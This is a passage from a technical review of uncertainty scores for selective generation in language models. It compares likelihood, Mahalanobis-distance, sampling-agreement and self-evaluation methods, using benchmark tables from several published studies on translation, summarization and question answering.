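| Collection | Perplexity | Input RMD | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sentences (in-domain) | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.321 |
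| News, 2014 | 0.337 | 0.091 | 0.361 |
| News discussion, 2015 (development set) | 0.352 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
| News discussion, 2015 (test set) | 0.375 | 0.115 | 0.410 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.197 | 0.382 |
| Medicine | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.230 |
| Koran | 0.222 | −0.071 | 0.161 |
| Information technology | 0.225 | −0.060 | 0.154 |
| Film subtitles | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.261 |
| Reddit comments | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.354 |
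| All ten together | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 |

Using distance did the most harm on the Koran and information technology text. Input RMD was high for both, correctly indicating that they were highly unfamiliar, but within each collection it tended to be higher for the better translations.

Six of the ten collections still improved. In some of them, input RMD was too weak to have helped if it had been unrelated to perplexity. On the 2014 news, for example, the formula predicts 0.303 if the two scores are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), well below the observed 0.361. A correlation of about −0.3 would explain the difference.

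### What happened as the system withheld more

Ren and colleagues also plotted average quality against the abstention rate. The areas under these curves can rank the scores within each column of the table below, but they can't be converted to prediction rejection ratios without the areas for random and perfect orderings.

| Score | Summaries, human ratings | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Translations, BLEURT |
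|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.458 | 0.221 | 0.627 |
| Input RMD | 0.466 | 0.214 | 0.623 |
| Output RMD | 0.474 | 0.221 | 0.618 |
| Rank sum with input RMD | 0.468 | 0.222 | 0.647 |
| Rank sum with output RMD | 0.478 | 0.228 | 0.646 |
| Regression | 0.481 | 0.229 | 0.645 |

The combined scores gave the highest average quality at almost every abstention rate on both tasks. For translations, the best rank sum also slightly beat COMET, which had an area of 0.644. Among single scores, output RMD beat perplexity on the human-rated summaries at nearly all rates, though the two tied under ROUGE-1.

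On translations, distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65 percent of the outputs. Few operators would accept withholding that many, so perplexity is the better single score for most practical purposes. Distance probably overtakes perplexity so late partly because a system that uses input RMD would tend to withhold the well-translated legal text last.

The researchers also counted how many outputs from each collection remained as the rank sum's abstention rate rose. The rank sum withheld summaries of anecdotes and chat dialogues first. It kept almost all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until the abstention rate passed 30 percent, and it kept the BBC summaries longest. Among translations, it withheld the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and legal text and the held-out sentences last. This order largely follows the average quality of each collection.

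### Gains between collections and within them

A score can do well on pooled data just by telling good collections from bad ones. Pooling four collections of 100 summaries gives 79,800 pairs, and about 75 percent of these compare summaries from different collections. The share is 90 percent in the translation experiments, which use ten collections of 1,000 sentences each. Pooled correlations therefore mostly measure how well a score ranks one collection against another.

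We can separate the two effects using the published correlations. If we ignore ties, the pooled τ is a weighted average of τ within collections and τ between them. For translations, the average τ within the ten collections is 0.300 for perplexity and 0.299 for the rank sum, so adding distance did not improve the average ranking within a collection. The whole pooled gain, from 0.286 to 0.361, came from comparisons between collections.

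The same calculation for summaries is rougher, because many of the human ratings are tied.

| Score | Average τ within collections | Implied τ between collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.148 | 0.35 |
| Output RMD | 0.190 | 0.45 |
| Rank sum with input RMD | 0.128 | 0.43 |
| Rank sum with output RMD | 0.251 | 0.47 |

Input RMD again improved the ranking only between collections and slightly weakened it within them. Output RMD improved the ranking both between and within collections. This result is the best evidence in the 2022 experiments that distance can help find bad outputs from a single source, though most of the improvement within collections came from CNN and Daily Mail stories and from chat dialogues. It also fits the idea that output embeddings respond to flaws in the summary itself.

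Researchers who evaluate automatic measures of translation quality have faced a similar problem. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes correlations computed over all translations at once from those computed separately for each source sentence or translation system and then averaged. Researchers check whether an evaluation is fair by using sentinel metrics, which lack information that a good measure should need. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that scores a translation from the source text alone and argues that such metrics should rank low. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites earlier work in which sentinel metrics showed that pooling all translations can be unfair.

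Input RMD resembles the source-only sentinel because it assigns the same score to a good and a bad translation of the same sentence. It is still a legitimate signal for selective generation, since a system can use it to abstain on inputs it handles badly. The gain holds in practice if the system receives a mixture of sources similar to the one tested.

However, these experiments used an artificial mixture, with equal numbers from each collection. If 95 percent of a summarizer's input came from the BBC, about 90 percent of pairs would consist of two BBC summaries, and on those the rank sum with output RMD was no better than perplexity (0.250 against 0.256). Distance could still help catch bad summaries among the remaining 5 percent, but the overall improvement would be much smaller than in the pooled results.

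## What toolkit benchmarks found for large language models

Much of the benefit of adding distance in the 2022 experiments came from distinguishing one dataset from another. Most benchmarks for large language models score each dataset separately, which is a harder test because distance scores can only help by distinguishing bad outputs from good ones within the same dataset.

The main evidence comes from LM-Polygraph, an open-source Python toolkit that computes many uncertainty scores on the same outputs. *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the toolkit with a first round of tests, and Vashurin and colleagues published a larger benchmark in 2024. Both rounds covered MD, RMD and robust density estimation on averaged decoder states, as well as HUQ-MD, the hybrid rule that relies on likelihood near familiar text and mixes in MD farther away.

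### First tests on two 7-billion-parameter models

Fadeeva and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B and LLaMA-2 7B on six datasets: email subject lines, BBC summaries, two kinds of question answering, and translation into English from German and French. They fitted the distance scores to 1,000 random training examples from each dataset. With ROUGE as the quality measure, HUQ-MD did not beat perplexity in any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its PRR equaled perplexity's in three, was lower by 0.05 or less in five, and was much lower in the four translation tests. The table gives the PRRs for those four.

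| Model and language | Perplexity | MD | Equal-weight prediction | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, German | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna, French | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA-2, German | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-2, French | 0.40 | −0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The prediction column uses the earlier formula for an equally weighted sum of two unrelated scores, with PRR in place of correlation. This is only a rough check, because PRR is not a correlation and HUQ is not a plain sum. Still, the numbers are consistent with MD having no useful information about translation quality but about as much influence on the HUQ score as perplexity. HUQ's weight and thresholds can prevent this, but only if they are tuned on outputs of known quality.

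Replacing MD with RMD brought LLaMA-2's French result back up to 0.35, still below perplexity alone, and made both of Vicuna's translation results worse.

### Question answering in the larger benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues used the versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B without instruction tuning. Their benchmark has seven datasets for selective generation, four of them for question answering. CoQA contains series of questions about passages, TriviaQA has trivia questions without a passage, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. The researchers tested up to 2,000 examples per dataset (100 per subject on MMLU) and again reserved 1,000 training examples for fitting the distance scores.

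The table gives the PRRs, calculated up to 50 percent abstention.

| Dataset | Stable LM: perplexity | MSP | MD | HUQ-MD | Mistral: perplexity | MSP | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.47 |
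| GSM8K | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

On its own, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than random on average, and it was worse than random on TriviaQA. Relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.00 and 0.02, and robust density estimation averaged 0.10 and 0.14.

HUQ-MD's average scores are among the best in the benchmark, and Vashurin and colleagues say it draws on the strengths of both signals. The results on individual datasets don't support that interpretation very well. On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, HUQ-MD scored within 0.01 of perplexity for both models, so adding distance made essentially no difference. For Stable LM on MMLU, switching from perplexity to MSP helped far more, raising the PRR from 0.41 to 0.52.

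GSM8K is the exception, since distance was informative by itself there and even beat perplexity for Mistral. The formula for two unrelated scores predicts 0.51 for Stable LM and 0.49 for Mistral, very close to HUQ-MD's 0.50 and 0.48. Distance may be informative on GSM8K because its answers are worked solutions of about 130 tokens, while answers in the other three datasets have three or four. A long solution that goes wrong may still differ noticeably from ordinary ones after averaging.

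On GSM8K, how much hidden-state distance helped depended on the model. For Mistral, HUQ-MD beat perplexity by 0.17 PRR but beat MSP by only 0.01, so MSP alone would have given nearly the whole gain without fitting a Gaussian. For Stable LM, MSP was worse than perplexity, and HUQ-MD had the highest PRR of any score on the dataset, at 0.50. The next best score, an average of the uncertainty at each token, reached 0.45.

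### Summaries and translations

The other three datasets are XSum (the BBC summaries), French–English translation and German–English translation. Vashurin and colleagues measured the quality of the generated text for each in two ways.

| Dataset and quality measure | Stable LM: perplexity | MD | HUQ-MD | Mistral: perplexity | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ROUGE | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
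| XSum, AlignScore | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.29 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| French–English, COMET | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| French–English, AlignScore | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| German–English, COMET | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| German–English, AlignScore | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

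HUQ-MD again performed almost the same as perplexity on translations, scoring within 0.01 of it in seven of the eight comparisons. The heavy losses of 2023 did not recur, presumably because the rule now gave distance very little influence.

On XSum, HUQ-MD was much worse than random under AlignScore for both models, although neither perplexity nor MD was nearly as bad. This is strange because combining two nearly useless rankings should normally give another nearly useless ranking. TokenSAR, a version of the average log-probability that gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning, stayed within 0.03 of perplexity on every other dataset, but its PRRs on XSum were −0.45 and −0.36, close to HUQ-MD's. HUQ-MD may therefore have used likelihood values that differ from those behind the perplexity row. Whatever the cause, the summaries averaged only 0.03 and 0.07 on AlignScore, so these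 figures are weak evidence against combining the two signals.

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped outputs from all the datasets by length. Perplexity's PRR fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those longer than 210. HUQ-MD's fell from 0.63 for the shortest outputs to 0.02 for those of 25 to 85 characters, and stayed near zero for most longer ones. Pooling the datasets may have caused much of HUQ-MD's drop. XSum summaries scored close to 0 on AlignScore and translations above 0.8, so a score could achieve a high PRR on the pooled outputs just by separating summaries from translations. HUQ replaces raw scores with ranks. If each dataset had its own reference set, a typical summary and a typical translation would receive about the same rank, so the ranks would no longer separate them.

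### Why distance added so little

The reference and test examples come from the same dataset, with no deliberate shift between them, so nearly every test example counts as familiar. Ren and colleagues found in 2022 that input distance barely improved ranking within a single dataset, which is the only kind of ranking the benchmark measures. The benchmark is a fair test for a system that always receives the same kind of input, but it can't show whether distance would catch a sudden change of source, which is the main reason to use distance.

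The lack of shift is probably not the whole explanation, because output distance had helped within some of the 2022 summary collections. The reference set probably also contributed, because the 1,000 reserved examples show what is typical of one dataset, not what Mistral and Stable LM learned in training.

The small size of that set also causes a mathematical problem. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, but 1,000 averaged states can vary in at most 999 independent directions. The fitted covariance matrix therefore has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions, so it lacks the inverse that the MD formula requires. Software can make the matrix invertible, for example by adding a small constant to every variance, but the constant then determines how much a deviation in those directions counts. By contrast, Ren and colleagues had 100,000 examples for a translator whose hidden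 states have 512 coordinates.

Robust density estimation avoids this problem by first reducing the number of dimensions. It did somewhat better than MD on question answering but worse on summaries and translations, where its mean PRRs were −0.09 and −0.08. More reference data might therefore help, but the dimension problem is unlikely to explain all of MD's weakness.

Averaging the hidden states is another likely cause. In a multiple-choice answer, the average covers only a few tokens and may reflect little beyond which letter the model chose. In a long answer, one wrong name or number barely changes the average. Later work computes distances token by token instead. Fadeeva and colleagues also point out that density scores miss ambiguous inputs on familiar subjects.

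### Agreement among repeated samples

If distance adds little to likelihood, another signal might add more. The most common alternative is to sample several answers to the same input and measure how much they agree. Disagreement suggests that the model is uncertain.

The degree-matrix score, or DegMat, uses only the sampled texts. A separate language model estimates whether each answer implies each of the others, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. For K answers,

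DegMat = 1 − (sum of all pairwise similarities, including each answer with itself) / K²

Suppose a model gives three answers, and two mean the same thing while the third is unrelated. The similarities of the answers with themselves add up to 3, and the matching pair adds 2 because it is counted in both directions. The total is 5 out of a possible 9, so the score is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44. Three matching answers would score 0, and three unrelated ones would score 0.67.

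Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) combines agreement among sampled answers with their likelihood. It first recalculates each answer's probability, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning. It then raises that probability if other probable samples have similar meanings, so an answer is not penalized when its probability is split among many phrasings.

On question answering, neither SAR nor DegMat improved on MSP. Mean PRRs for Stable LM and Mistral were 0.41 and 0.48 with SAR, 0.40 and 0.44 with DegMat, and 0.43 and 0.48 with MSP. On summaries and translations, SAR and DegMat were clearly better, both averaging about 0.26 for each model, compared with 0.12 and 0.18 for MSP and 0.08 and 0.14 for HUQ-MD. The breakdown by length shows the same pattern.

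| Output length in characters | Perplexity | MSP | SAR | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The high figures for long outputs are again partly due to pooling datasets. On individual translation and summarization datasets, DegMat's PRR under AlignScore never exceeded 0.31. But it was positive on all of them, so agreement also helped within datasets.

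Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that when a model puts most of its probability on one short answer, random sampling keeps returning that answer, and the agreement score can vary a lot from run to run. They propose instead collecting the alternatives with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step.

Vashurin and colleagues also tested a correction to likelihood that doesn't require sampling whole answers. For each token, claim-conditioned probability classifies the model's main alternatives as keeping or contradicting the meaning, then computes the share of their probability that goes to those that keep it. An alternative date therefore lowers the score, but an alternative spelling doesn't. The method matched MSP on question answering, with mean PRRs of 0.43 and 0.48, and gave the best result for Mistral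 on GSM8K (0.53).

Claim-conditioned probability was more useful on individual claims. When Mistral 7B wrote biographies in English, the method detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for MSP and 0.62 for perplexity. It could help catch errors like the wrong birth year described earlier. This test did not include distance scores.

### Multiplying likelihood by agreement

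Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two signals more simply. Their score starts from an output y, takes M further samples, and multiplies a likelihood score u(y) by the average dissimilarity between y and the samples:

CoCoA(y) = u(y) × (1/M) × [(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂) + … + (1 − s_M)]

Here sᵢ is the similarity in meaning between y and sample i, rated by a small language model. The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk, a method for choosing the output with the lowest expected loss. If the loss is 1 whenever another sample differs from y in any way, the expected loss is 1 − p(y|x), which is MSP. If the loss is the dissimilarity in meaning, the expected loss is the average disagreement. CoCoA multiplies this average disagreement by the model's uncertainty about y.

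Suppose a model writes "It's Paris" with probability 0.3, and nearly all its other samples also name Paris, with an average dissimilarity of 0.05. The answer's CoCoA score is (1 − 0.3) × 0.05 = 0.035. A second answer has probability 0.6, but its samples name different cities and have an average dissimilarity of 0.5, so its score is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2. MSP alone would have ranked the first answer as riskier.

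Multiplying the two scores also avoids the problem of scale. Doubling every value of one score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, so the rule needs neither ranks nor a tuned weight. Adding the scores worked less well in the researchers' tests. But if one score is near zero, the whole product is small, so a confident error passes as safe, especially if the model repeats it in every sample.

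The researchers tested three models that had not been instruction-tuned on the same seven datasets as the 2024 benchmark. "Predicted agreement" in the table refers to a version of the score that needs less computation.

| Model and task | MSP | Agreement alone | MSP × agreement | MSP × predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.449 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 | 0.502 |
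| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.358 |
| Mistral 7B, questions | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Mistral 7B, translation | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.497 | 0.480 |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 0.287 | 0.051 | 0.330 | 0.309 |
| Falcon 3 7B, questions | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Falcon 3 7B, translation | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.505 | 0.514 |
| Falcon 3 7B, summaries | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.257 | 0.242 |

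The product, which combines likelihood with agreement, beat MSP in all nine cases, by an average of 0.04 on questions, 0.13 on translations and 0.05 on summaries. It also beat SAR in every case. Likelihood alone did much better on summaries than it had in 2024, possibly because the researchers now used AlignScore to compare each summary with the article.

In a version that needs less computation, Vashurin and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the agreement score from hidden states in the middle of the model, such as the 16th layer of Mistral. Training requires sampled answers for a set of example inputs but no judgments of quality. After training, the system generates only one answer, and the network's prediction is used as the second factor.

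This version also beat MSP in all nine cases, so hidden states contain information about quality that likelihood lacks, on the same datasets where MD captured almost none. MD assigns high risk to hidden states that are unusual in any direction, whereas a trained network can learn which directions are associated with disagreement. The network also uses a different layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

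Full CoCoA needs all the extra samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a strong upper bound for methods of this kind, but one that may require too much computation where latency is critical.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Some of the researchers who had proposed combining perplexity with distance soon tried self-evaluation instead for large language models. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for abandoning distance: the training data of such models are too large to describe with a fitted distribution, and extracting hidden states from a complex production system takes considerable engineering work.

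Their alternative has the model judge a whole answer by predicting one token. The model first writes four candidate answers. One method then prompts the model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the confidence score. Another lists the candidates as multiple-choice options and has the model choose one. A hybrid selects an answer by multiple choice and scores it with the yes–no question. It can also subtract the probability of a "none of the above" option from this score, which helps when all four candidates are wrong.

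The researchers tested the scores on TruthfulQA and, for summarization, on 1,000 Reddit posts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling good answers from bad ones.

| Score | TruthfulQA, PaLM 2 | TruthfulQA, GPT-3 | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.398 | 0.405 | 0.498 |
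| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.501 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.738 | 0.485 | 0.523 |
| Probability of "Yes", other candidates shown | 0.688 | 0.514 | 0.552 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 0.753 | not tested | 0.521 |

The large improvement for PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA did not carry over to GPT-3, which remained close to chance, or to Reddit summaries, where the best self-evaluation score beat length-normalized likelihood by only 0.02 AUROC. TruthfulQA is also an unusually bad test for likelihood, because people often repeat popular misconceptions in writing. Each score was also used to choose which of the four candidates to show, so the AUROCs in a column describe different sets of answers. The summaries were labeled good or bad by an automatic judge that agreed with human raters only 71 percent of the time, which would pull every AUROC on that task toward 0.5.

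Self-evaluation takes one or two more passes through the model after it writes the four candidates. It also seems to need a capable model. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, a similar yes–no check had mean PRRs of 0.03 for Stable LM and −0.03 for Mistral on question answering. With GPT-4o-mini, asking the model to state its confidence worked better than measuring agreement among samples on MMLU (0.44 against at most 0.32 for similarity-based sampling scores), but worse on CoQA and TriviaQA.

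### Tests on models from 2026

Sampling no longer has a clear lead in newer tests. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared scores on 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, using questions about conversations, news articles and medical records. Sampling methods generated about ten times as many tokens as methods that need only one answer. On the news questions with Gemma, for example, sampling methods used 210 tokens per question, while single-answer methods used 21.

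The extra tokens did not always help. On the news questions with Gemma, semantic entropy, one of the sampling methods, had an AUROC of 0.612, while a score computed from the hidden states of a single answer had 0.696. With Qwen on the same questions, semantic entropy had 0.761, slightly higher than the 0.751 of the researchers' own single-answer method. On medical records, their method had 0.770 and semantic entropy had 0.667.

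The Logit Magnitude method uses the raw values the model computes for its top candidate tokens before converting them into probabilities. Probabilities show only how the candidates compare with one another, while the raw values also show how strongly the model supports them overall. The method averages only the highest-scoring tokens, so a long, predictable answer does not dilute the average. It can also stop early, once the set of highest-scoring tokens stops changing.

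The hidden-state score in these tests measures how hidden states change across layers and tokens, not their distance from reference text. Its performance varied widely. On medical records with Gemma, it had the smallest area under the curve of accuracy against abstention, 0.515, compared with 0.745 for a simple average of token uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues also tested larger versions of both models, from 9 to 35 billion parameters. With these models, they left out the sampling methods and did not include distance from reference text, so the results don't show whether distance helps a larger model. They did test a small network that predicts Logit Magnitude from an embedding of the question, before the model writes anything. On news questions with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, the network's area under the accuracy curve was 0.836, almost equal to the 0.846 for Logit Magnitude itself.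 With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the gap on the same questions was larger, with 0.599 for the network and 0.652 for Logit Magnitude.

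## Token-level distances combined with likelihood by regression

A likely reason distance added so little in the LM-Polygraph benchmark is that the hidden states were averaged over the whole answer. Agnimo and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 with Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. On averaged hidden states, MD and RMD each ranked among the five worst uncertainty scores in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and robust density estimation did so in 7. They suggest that the hidden states of a made-up answer need not be unusual, because the answer still comes from the same model.

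Vazhentsev et al. (2025) compute a distance for every token instead, and use judged examples to learn how much weight to give each layer.

### From token distances to one score

The method needs training prompts from the task and a way to judge the model's answers to them. It has six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompts, judge each answer, and split the prompts into two parts.
2. In the first part, keep only the answers that pass a quality threshold. At each layer, fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of all the tokens in these answers.
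3. For each answer in the second part, compute the MD of every output token at every layer, then average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten with PCA.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality from the ten numbers, and reverse the sign so that higher means more uncertain.
6. Refit the Gaussians on both parts of the data, and keep the regression.

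The RMD version also fits a background Gaussian at each layer, using all the tokens the model generates for prompts from a background dataset. It subtracts each token's distance to this background before averaging. The regression's output is called SATMD when it uses MD and SATRMD when it uses RMD.

The split matters because a Gaussian fits the tokens used to estimate it better than new ones. Training the regression on the same answers would therefore use distances that are smaller than those for new answers. The PCA step is meant to reduce overfitting in the regression, since distances at different layers can be strongly correlated. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models tested, has 32 layers.

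### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose hidden states have one dimension and the reference Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Three answers have four tokens each.

| Answer | Hidden states of its tokens | MD of the average | Average of the MDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, −4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Answer A contains two very unusual tokens, but their hidden states cancel out when we average them, so the answer looks perfectly familiar. If we compute each token's distance before averaging, those two tokens contribute 16 each and the average is 8.

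By Saghir's formula, the average MD of an answer's tokens equals the MD of their average hidden state plus a term for how widely the hidden states scatter. Averaging the hidden states first discards the scatter term, which accounts for all of answer A's score.

Averaging first has an advantage for answers like C, whose tokens all deviate slightly in the same direction. If tokens vary independently, the average of four has a variance of 0.25, so a Gaussian fitted to such averages would give answer C an MD of 4. That is four times the typical value, while C's token-level distance of 1 is ordinary. Sequence-level distance may therefore be better at recognizing an unusual subject, and token-level distance at finding a few odd words.

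Averaging still dilutes token-level distances in long answers. If one token has an MD of 16 and the other 99 have an MD of 1, the average is only 1.15.

Working with tokens also provides more reference data. Two thousand summaries of 50 tokens each provide 100,000 hidden states but only 2,000 averages, too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 coordinates. The effective gain in data is less than fiftyfold because tokens from the same summary are not independent.

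### Two ways to add likelihood

The first combined score, SATRMD+MSP, gives the regression the output's probability as an eleventh input. If c₁ to c₁₀ are the numbers from the PCA step, the score is

uncertainty = b₀ + b₁c₁ + … + b₁₀c₁₀ + b₁₁ × p(y|x)

The other, HUQ-SATRMD, uses the rank-based HUQ rule to combine SATRMD and MSP. Because SATRMD is already a prediction of quality, an output counts as "in-domain" when the regression predicts high quality, rather than when the output is close to familiar text.

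When more probable answers are more likely to be wrong, a regression can fit a positive b₁₁, so that higher likelihood raises the uncertainty score. HUQ never gives likelihood a negative weight, so it can leave out a misleading likelihood score but can't reverse it.

Raw probability is also a crude input because nearly all long outputs have probabilities close to zero, so it mainly separates short, predictable outputs from the rest. HUQ uses ranks, which preserve the order among long outputs.

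### Results on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three summarization datasets and eight question-answering datasets. Most of the datasets have 2,000 or 5,000 training examples and up to 2,000 test examples from the same source, but TruthfulQA has only 408 training examples. They calculated PRR over all abstention rates, whereas the LM-Polygraph tables cover only rates up to 50 percent.

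Distances on averaged hidden states again had PRRs near or below zero on most datasets. On GSM8K they were informative, as in the earlier benchmark, but did not beat MSP. Using earlier layers did not fix the poor results. Token-level MD did better on every dataset except SAMSum, where the two methods were about equal, and it usually worked best with the model's middle layers.

The researchers then ranked their two combined scores against 12 others in 16 comparisons, counting five datasets twice because they have two quality measures. On Llama, SATRMD+MSP had the best mean rank at 2.94, followed by HUQ-SATRMD at 3.44. SAPLMA, a small neural network that predicts correctness directly from hidden states, was next at 5.50. Mean ranks were 6.50 for SAR, which samples several answers, 7.38 for perplexity and 7.81 for MSP. On Gemma, the two combined scores again had the best mean ranks, 3.31 and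 3.62, against 8.81 for MSP.

The table shows the PRRs. The quality measure is accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and AlignScore for the other datasets. PubMedQA and MedQUAD contain biomedical and medical questions with long answers.

| Dataset | Llama: MSP | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | Gemma: MSP | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.179 | −0.139 | 0.239 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
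| CNN/DailyMail | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.362 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.202 | −0.214 | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.304 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.575 | −0.071 | 0.479 | 0.496 | 0.528 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.353 | 0.187 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.368 |
| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.592 | 0.642 | 0.425 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.669 |
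| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.450 | 0.419 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.515 | 0.475 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.588 | 0.635 | 0.607 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.646 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 0.450 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| Mean | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.410 | 0.441 | 0.289 | 0.373 | 0.443 | 0.473 |

Both combined scores had a higher mean PRR than MSP or SATRMD alone, for both models. This is the clearest improvement so far from combining distance and likelihood in large language models, but it varies a lot between datasets.

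On MMLU, adding distance helped only for the model whose likelihood was weak on its own. With Llama, SATRMD+MSP reached 0.816, compared with 0.405 for MSP alone. With Gemma, MSP alone already scored 0.784, and adding distance lowered this slightly to 0.769.

On the three datasets with short free-form answers (CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA), likelihood was hard to improve on. SATRMD+MSP beat MSP only on TriviaQA, by less than 0.02 for each model. HUQ-SATRMD beat MSP only on SciQ, by 0.071 for Llama and 0.021 for Gemma. Gains were larger and more consistent on long answers and on XSum, where MSP was often no better than random.

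The combined scores' main failure is on CNN/DailyMail. With Llama, both did worse under AlignScore than MSP alone, and much worse than perplexity, which reached a PRR of 0.242. SATRMD was uninformative, with a PRR of −0.004. With Gemma, no score in the comparison exceeded 0.128.

### How much of the gain comes from distance

Some of the improvement over MSP may have little to do with distance. Gemma's answers on PubMedQA provide a good test, with ROUGE as the quality measure:

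| Score | PRR |
|---|---|
| MSP | −0.526 |
| Perplexity | 0.557 |
| SATMD | −0.018 |
| HUQ with SATMD and MSP | −0.527 |
| Regression with SATMD's inputs and MSP | 0.581 |

SATMD was useless by itself, so the regression probably reached 0.581 mainly by reversing the likelihood score. HUQ couldn't reverse the score and reproduced MSP's failure almost exactly. Perplexity did well, so length caused most of MSP's failure. Replacing MSP with perplexity would have helped nearly as much as the regression, without needing distances or labels.

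On other datasets, switching to perplexity does not match SATRMD+MSP. With Llama on GSM8K, for example, PRR was 0.259 for perplexity, 0.380 for MSP and 0.642 for SATRMD+MSP. SATRMD+MSP beat both likelihood scores in 11 of 16 comparisons with Llama and 10 of 16 with Gemma. But the researchers did not report a regression trained on likelihood alone, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain comes from distance and how much from learning task-specific patterns from labels.

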